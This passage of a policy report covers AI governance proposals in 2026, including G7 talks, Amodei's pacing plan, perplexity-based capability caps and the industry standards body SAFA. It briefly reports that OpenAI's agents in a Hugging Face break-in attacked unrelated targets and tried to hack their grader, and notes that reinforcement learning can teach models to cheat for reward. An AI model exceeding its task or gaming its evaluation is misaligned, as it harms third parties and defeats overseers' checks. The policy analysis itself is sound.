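Smaller competitors object to the leading developers' role in writing the rules. Pielemeier and colleagues cite Cohere, a Canadian developer, among the companies that have opposed those developers' calls for regulation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

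The large companies reply that their plans exempt small developers and that outside testing has wide support. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" that third parties should test AI systems. The exemptions address much of the complaint about cost, but agreement among frontier developers does not address the complaint that they are setting the terms. Google signed a statement in July 2026 supporting open-weight models, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. That shows some regard for open developers, although Hassabis's plan could keep their models off the US market if the models failed its tests.

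Accusations of capture can be self-serving too, because a warning that regulation will protect the largest companies is also useful to an investor who wants no regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations made by companies, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders later became major donors to Leading the Future.

### Which motives the evidence can separate

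There is fairly strong evidence that the companies are not trying to crush start-ups and do not want legal immunity above all, since they proposed such high thresholds and renounced immunity in writing. Their motives also differ. A single national rulebook matters much more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, and Meta's opposition to pre-release review is hard to explain by a wish to escape a race.

Motives are much harder to tell apart when they lead to the same proposal. A developer that fears its own technology and one that only wants to hold back its rivals would both ask for a binding law that covers everyone. A developer that wants to prevent strict state laws and one that wants to avoid duplicate paperwork would both ask for federal law to preempt state law.

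A strong federal law would provide a better test of companies' motives. If Congress held every American frontier developer to the same standard, competition would explain much less of what each company did beyond it. A company that kept paying for precautions the law did not require would show that it wanted more than equal treatment with its rivals. If it cut back to the legal minimum, its earlier caution would look more like a response to the threat of regulation.

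## June to December 2026: company plans for international rules

A US law on frontier AI would not bind a developer that trains and sells its models elsewhere. OpenAI took up this problem in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

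OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority over every project above a set level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme feasible. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of it, and individual countries could then adopt it. The authority would deal only with existential risk, leaving each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

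The three did not explain how inspectors would enter a country that had not signed an agreement. IAEA inspectors work under agreements that governments have accepted. If a government breaks its agreement, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it.

### The request at Évian

Three years later, on June 17, 2026, about a dozen executives joined the G7 leaders and several guests for a closed lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports the main remarks. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with other democracies. Altman wanted an international forum to set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of risks and give governments a place to cooperate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

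Amodei was the most specific about whom to exclude. An unnamed source told CNBC that he wanted countries to exclude China while cooperating on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that President Trump and his officials discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global standards. Four months earlier, the White House had rejected global governance of AI outright. The two positions are compatible because a US-led body is unlikely to overrule Washington. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

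Five days before the lunch, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its best models, which gave other governments a new reason to be wary of American leadership. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, describes growing calls in Europe for "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology companies. A US-led body could reduce the risk of another sudden cut-off if it published the conditions for access, but it could also make that dependence permanent.

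Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He added that OpenAI was an American company and would follow American law, though it respected the sovereignty of the other democracies in the room. This left open what would happen when their rules conflicted with American law.

### Certificates, access and markets

Most of the companies' plans from 2026 rely on access to something that developers or their governments want, such as American models, advanced chips or foreign customers, and none depends on a treaty that every country has signed. The hardest case for all of them is a developer in a country that refuses to join. Such a developer might train frontier models on computers at home, sell mainly to domestic customers and publish its models' weights.

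Altman described the strongest form of pressure in a Financial Times article that summer. According to Axios, he proposed a US-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. A country that lost its certification could lose access to American models, and its developers could lose their customers in member countries.

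That would be a serious threat to most countries, because they have no frontier developer of their own. Altman's leverage is therefore greatest over countries that could not build a dangerous model anyway. The developer in the example would lose some exports, but it doesn't need American models. By publishing its weights, it would also give other uncertified countries a substitute, which would weaken the forum's influence over them.

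Google's June white paper proposed a milder arrangement, in which other governments would sign reciprocity agreements with the United States. A model verified by FARO, the industry-funded body Google wants, would then automatically count as verified in those countries, so a developer could go through one process instead of a dozen. A country that refused to sign would face no penalty, but its developers would have to seek approval separately in each market that required it.

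Reciprocity can work well when both sides check roughly the same things, but FARO would at first check only paperwork. If the EU recognised FARO's verification in place of its own procedures under the AI Act, it could end up with a weaker check, because the Commission can test a model itself. Google describes only other countries recognising American checks, and hopes that FARO "could set the global benchmark". A European government would presumably want the United States to recognise European tests in return.

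### Amodei's plan to slow down

By September, Amodei wanted more than common standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. He had thought little of such proposals in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. The second was that in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

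The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety commitments and its training methods. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and called on governments to require it of its competitors.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
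3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and deal with the problem of verifying compliance.

The first two steps would not affect the developer in the refusing country, and neither would Anthropic's proposed standards body, which would have the power to slow or pause releases. Only the third step would, and it would require something like an arms-control agreement, in which each side accepts a limit because the other does and both can check compliance. Checking would be difficult because, unlike missile silos, which can be counted in satellite images, a data centre training a frontier model can look much the same from above as one answering customers' questions.

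Without such an agreement, democracies can gain no more time by slowing down than the length of their lead. If American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and cut their speed by half, the Chinese developers catch up after 16 months. The Americans make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain eight months for safety work. If they slow only to three-quarters speed, the Chinese developers need 32 months to catch up, but the Americans still gain eight months.

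Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. By this reckoning, the United States would need either a lead of that length or a way to slow China as well. Chip restrictions might slow Chinese developers, and pacing itself might too, to the extent that they learn from American models and would have less to learn from. If neither slows them enough, the plan depends on the third step.

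Amodei also sets his most awkward condition for this step. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade. Such a threat could get China to negotiate while it still needs foreign chips, but it would also give China another reason to make its own, which would weaken the threat.

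In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether the lead matters as much as Amodei believes. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei would need to show which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little. If Bauschard is right, the United States could safely offer China better terms than Amodei has in mind.

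The table shows how much pressure each plan would put on a developer whose country stays out.

| Plan | Means of pressure | Developer that needs American chips or foreign customers | Self-sufficient developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 authority | Inspections and limits on deployment | None unless its government admits inspectors | None unless its government admits inspectors |
| Altman's forum | Access to frontier models and markets | Strong | Weak: some lost exports |
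| Google's reciprocity | Faster approval in member countries | Weak: separate approval in each market | Almost none |
| Amodei's three steps | Chip restrictions, then negotiation | Strong while it lacks chips of its own | Depends on a deal with its government |

### How money laundering rules spread without a treaty

Rules can gain force in other countries without a treaty, as has happened in finance. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) notes that the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force cannot fine anyone, but it publishes a blacklist, and listed countries have trouble in the financial markets.

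The second example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis it wrote the Basel III standards, which set how much capital banks must hold against losses, and national banking regulators enforced them. Central bankers founded the committee in 1974, although Brookings says the G7 created it after the crisis. The earlier date slightly helps the comparison, because the committee already had more than thirty years of cooperation behind it when governments needed a strict standard, but an AI body would have none.

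Governments could copy both methods. A national regulator could write an international testing standard into its own law, as bank regulators did with Basel III. Insurers, cloud companies and large corporate customers could refuse to deal with developers that had not met the standard, much as banks avoid a blacklisted country. A developer in a country that rejected the standard would then face higher costs even if its own government did nothing.

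The comparison with finance is weaker when a developer does not need outsiders. An international bank needs other banks to operate, but anyone with a model's weights can run it on any suitable computer. Even in finance, exclusion does not always produce compliance. North Korea, for example, has been on the task force's blacklist for many years. Rules against money laundering keep most of their benefits despite one holdout, but one holdout may be enough to defeat rules on models that could help to start a pandemic.

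Brookings advises the G7 to accept the executives' offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. It considers the offer self-serving, since companies that sell worldwide save money when every country has the same rules. OpenAI wants one federal law instead of fifty state ones for the same reason. Brookings also wants the standards to cover competition, for example by giving smaller developers access to computing power. That would make the standards more useful to the public but harder to agree on, because the companies whose cooperation the G7 needs would have to give something up.

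### What governments proposed in the autumn

On September 22, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, a group of governments called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. They also called for countries to explore an international body that would set and enforce standards, a proposal closer to OpenAI's original idea. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), citing Al Jazeera, reports that 20 countries and the European Union joined the call. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports 21, including the Netherlands but not the United States or China.

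According to the UN panel, those two countries have roughly 90% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The signatories therefore could not control where most frontier models are trained, but they could control sales in their own markets, as the EU already does. A group of this size could use market access much as Altman wants a US-led forum to use it, without US agreement. It could not regulate a model that a company used only inside its own laboratories in California, where Amodei expects some of the greatest danger to arise.

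In the same week, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The council can impose obligations on every UN member, which no body in the companies' plans could do. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it cannot impose rules while they disagree. The American president had other priorities that week. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) contrasts him with the leaders who wanted stronger protections.

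On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa as well as the United States and the other G7 countries, so an agreement there would partly answer the complaint about exclusion. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and Burnham has not proposed a penalty for countries that ignore the compact. According to Business Quarter, he has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so slow negotiations could delay a law that Britain could pass by itself.

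Most countries would have no seat in a body drawn from the G7 and its partners, but many might still join a US-led scheme. Governments put help with acquiring and using AI ahead of safety in their submissions to the UN dialogue, and Altman's forum could offer certified countries access to the best models in return for following rules that others had written. Whether that exchange is fair depends on how the forum would make decisions, and Altman's remarks at Évian leave unclear who would vote.

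### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On the day of Burnham's announcement, OpenAI proposed an agreement that developers could make without waiting for governments. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The 2023 proposal had included a similar idea, a cap on how much frontier AI could improve each year.

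As Constantin explains, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and cited OpenAI's pause in September, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost".

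A limit on capability requires a way to measure it. The week before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

#### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. For a text of N pieces, one multiplies those N probabilities together, divides 1 by the product and takes the Nth root.

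Suppose the test text has four words, and the model gave the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

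Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

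The acceleration makes the choice of limit urgent. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have needed more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below its latest model, but at the new rate it would need less than four months. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027. Such a burst could shorten the time again.

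Perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects gains from better pretraining methods, which a count of operations misses. A commenter from METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), made much the same point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

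#### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Pretraining loss does not measure any improvement from this stage. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability but had roughly the same loss, so a perplexity limit would not have distinguished between them.

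A limit on perplexity would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, because they could not lower their loss any further. Reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, since a model rewarded for results may learn to get the reward by cheating. Companies could also develop better training methods while they waited, then advance quickly once the limit rose. This second problem would arise under any limit that allowed research to continue, including one on computing power.

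In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the frontier gained 20 points in a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would still gain about 10. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Under a real cap, those companies would try harder to improve in other ways, so the slowdown would probably be smaller.

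Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that it would score terribly on ordinary text. In the four-word example, suppose the better model gave three of the correct words a probability of 1/2 but gave the fourth, which contains a Z, a probability of only one in a million. Its perplexity would be about 53 instead of 2. By this measure it would look far weaker than the first model, although it would be better at everything except using the letter Z.

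An inspector who saw the individual predictions would immediately spot such a crude trick, but subtler tricks spread over many words would be harder to find. Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity is harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe, because it at least involves a concrete number. They think the proposal would be good, but not as good as other plans for pacing, and they would use perplexity limits alongside other measures.

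Pachocki concedes that comparing companies is also difficult. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, and a model will do better on text that resembles its training data. Models also divide text into pieces of different sizes, which changes the score unless someone converts it to a common unit, such as loss per character. A shared limit would need a shared test text that no company had trained on. Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so perplexity cannot fall to 1, and a small drop near the unknown minimum might represent a large gain in ability.

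#### Who would check

Altman and Brockman wrote that every frontier lab should be willing to commit never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, a company could make the commitment and still disagree with its competitors about when it applied.

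Amodei's embedded evaluators could do the checking. Developers already track loss throughout a training run, so an evaluator with an employee's access could see a model approaching the limit weeks before anyone could test the finished model. The company could then stop training before the model reached it, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities usually come after the company has paid for the model.

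In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay on Amodei's plan, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A leader can benefit from an agreement that keeps companies in their current order. However, Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the plan, though their companies had less to gain from preserving Anthropic's position. If companies chose the limits themselves, governments and the public would have no say in how much risk was acceptable, even if the evaluators reported every figure honestly.

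The developer in the refusing country would also have no evaluator working on site, and its loss figures would stay private unless it published them. If it released the weights of its pretrained model, anyone could measure the perplexity and check whether the model had crossed the limit, but by then nobody could take the model back.

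## September 2026: a standards body run by the industry

In the summer of 2026, the main plans for an American standards body gave the federal government a supervisory role. A federal agency would have overseen both Google's FARO and the body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to start a body without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

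### How the government dropped out of the plan

White House officials took up Hassabis's idea in August. Mid-month, they described a new regulator to President Trump and to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Zhang's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting. They based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that polices US stockbrokers. It would have tested advanced models for risks before their wide release.

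Trump telephoned Mark Zuckerberg in the week of August 17, and two unnamed people later gave different accounts of the call. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg objected to the proposal. The other source said that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to scrap it, but argued that the body's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach, as The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports. Meta declined to comment. Both accounts fit Zuckerberg's public essay of August 10, which argued against delaying releases. Even the milder advice could have weakened the body, because leaders who disliked strict rules would probably have made little use of its powers.

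Officials were also considering a voluntary scheme modelled on the Motion Picture Association's film ratings. Its main advocate was David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who compared a government regulator to a vehicle licensing office where models would queue for approval. In a podcast on August 21, Sacks said that the film association had prevented more intrusive government intervention by promoting standards. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, points out that both options left the work to the industry, so officials were only arguing about how much self-regulation to allow.

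Constantin also sees a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after companies contact the White House. The clearest earlier example is from May, when Trump called off an executive order on powerful AI models just before he was due to sign it. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order, while OpenAI had supported it. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that Musk and Meta denied influencing the decision. The order Trump signed in June gave the government less time with a model than a May draft had.

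A later draft order, which would have created the standards body, also stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations can be true, since this opposition may have reduced support within the administration. According to TRT Haber's *Musk ve Zuckerberg yapay zeka düzenleme planlarını geciktirmek için Trump ile görüştü*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Musk was also among the executives who took their concerns about new restrictions directly to Trump.

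The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to Li. Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that on September 2, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were still arguing for industry practices developed alongside government oversight, so the companies had not obviously been trying to avoid supervision. They probably gave up on a federal supervisor because they could not get one.

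### What the companies have confirmed

On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. It traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane also confirmed the collaboration.

Almost everything else comes from a single September 24 article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. It is the source for the body's name, its lack of government oversight and the hope of a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Many outlets repeated the story, but that does not confirm it, and Stan noted that The Next Web had not verified it.

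Li gives the fullest summary of what SAFA would do:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The Frontier Model Forum already publishes guidance on some of these subjects, but SAFA might also test models. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should. CAISI, the government's testing office, does some of this testing now, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up.

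Membership was also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Li reports that the working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though SAFA's standards could cover them later. The standards may have little effect on these developers, because the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes them as voluntary, and no report has described any enforcement powers.

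The group had discussed several well-known people for its senior positions, including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not approached all of these people. Barnes has long experience of testing frontier models, but she would have a conflict of interest if SAFA set the qualifications for evaluators such as METR.

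The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to JRJ's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders helped fund the election campaign against state AI rules. That background might win the administration's trust but would worry people who want a strict standards body.

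As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have announced SAFA's launch, its leaders or its rules. OpenAI also supports a separate project called Appia. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says Appia will translate international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. It is unclear how SAFA and Appia would divide the work.

### Where FINRA gets its force

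FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 firms and about 630,000 registered representatives. Its members fund it, but most of its power comes from federal law.

The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA. FINRA writes rules for these firms and submits them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. The SEC generally publishes a proposed rule for comment before approving or rejecting it, and it can change FINRA's existing rules. If a firm breaks a rule, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

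A firm that disputes a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. It can't escape by resigning, because it would lose the right to do business with the public.

| Source of force | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes, by federal statute | No |
| Rules approved by a public regulator | Yes, by the SEC | No |
| Power to fine | Yes | None reported |
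| Power to expel | Yes, which ends a firm's business with the public | None reported; an expelled developer could keep selling |
| Appeal to a public regulator | Yes, to the SEC | No |

SAFA could create some of these powers by contract. Its members might agree in advance to pay fines, or to deposit money they would lose if they broke a rule. But if SAFA fined a developer $50 million for releasing a model without the agreed tests, the developer could refuse to pay, give up its membership and any deposit, and keep the model on sale. Fines would therefore work only while membership was worth more to the company than breaking the rule.

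Giving SAFA stronger powers later would probably require bringing the government back in. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not put a firm out of business under federal law without prior government review.

FINRA is also an imperfect template for a body that tests AI. It mainly supervises how firms behave and plays almost no part in approving new investment products, as Ifeng's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026) notes. A body that tested each new AI model before release would work more like a medicines regulator.

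A body with legal powers may also fail to use them. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reviewed how the organization had handled the case of Allen Stanford, a financier who ran a multibillion-dollar fraud. Staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 but did not investigate the fraud properly.

### Evidence from chemicals and nuclear power

The US chemical industry has tried self-regulation with little enforcement. Its trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and the transport of chemicals, but in the 1990s the association did not require outside checks or expel companies for ignoring the codes.

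King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 facilities owned by roughly 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can join for the sake of its reputation and then do little.

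The dirtier companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways that also slowed their progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they found that participation cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

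The difference may come from who bears the harm. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes the news the same day, while air pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same holds for AI, SAFA might do more to prevent the theft of model weights, which hurts the developer directly, than to prevent harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

The best-known successful example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shares them with the assembled chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant is badly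 run is embarrassed in front of peers.

A poor grade can be expensive as well as embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can close them, backs up both pressures.

In 2010, James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and that the usual number was now zero. Not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison.

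*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), a history of INPO, shows how much the institute depended on the government regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

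INPO had several advantages that Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s. It covered every operator and inspected the plants, a bad grade cost operators money, and a regulator could act when persuasion failed. SAFA might carry out similar inspections if it decides to test models itself. It would not have a regulator behind it and, at first, would not include all the frontier developers.

Nuclear operators also had unusually strong reasons to watch one another. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, all operators must contribute, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million per reactor. AI developers have no such shared liability. They share some political risk, since the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models strengthened the case for regulating all of them, but they can also gain customers when a rival has an accident.

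Competition also makes sharing information harder. In the 1980s most electric utilities were regional monopolies, so one could show its operating methods to another without losing business. Anthropic would take a much bigger risk if it let a team with OpenAI staff examine its training methods. SAFA could use independent inspectors instead, but then it could not draw on experts who do the same work at other developers, as INPO does with people who run similar plants.

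Insurers or large customers could supply some of the missing pressure. If business insurers refused to cover companies that used models SAFA had not assessed, a developer would lose sales by staying out. There are no reports that SAFA has arranged anything like this.

### What competitors may agree on

SAFA would bring together three companies that compete for the same customers, which creates an antitrust problem. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output, whatever the justification. They judge most technical standards by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

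Much of SAFA's reported work therefore looks fairly safe under antitrust law. Rivals can usually agree on a method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, a form for reporting incidents or the qualifications of an auditor. An agreement to delay all new models by six months would be far riskier, because it would resemble a cut in output. Amodei's plan for developers in democracies to limit their rate of progress faces the same difficulty.

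Such an agreement may be illegal even if there is a good safety reason for it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and only Congress could make an exception. Developers who say that a commercial race makes AI dangerous make a similar argument.

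Companies can also break the law by using standards to shut out competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that acting through the standards process did not protect one of the steel companies from antitrust liability.

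Smaller developers see this danger in SAFA. On September 13 Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to "who writes them". If SAFA's three founders set a test that open models could not pass, his complaint would resemble the plastic conduit maker's. Giving open developers seats and votes would reduce the unfairness and the legal risk.

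A 2004 federal law gives some protection to standards organisations that are open and balanced and have an appeals process. If they notify the government, courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work and cannot award triple damages against them. But the law does not protect the companies that take part.

FINRA has stronger protection from antitrust claims because courts often set antitrust law aside where it would conflict with the SEC's supervision. Without a federal supervisor, SAFA could not make that argument and would lack FINRA's powers. Punishing developers would also be legally dangerous for SAFA. For example, if Google's cloud business refused to host a rival because SAFA had failed the rival's model, the rival could call this a boycott organised by its competitors.

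#### The subscribers' lawsuit

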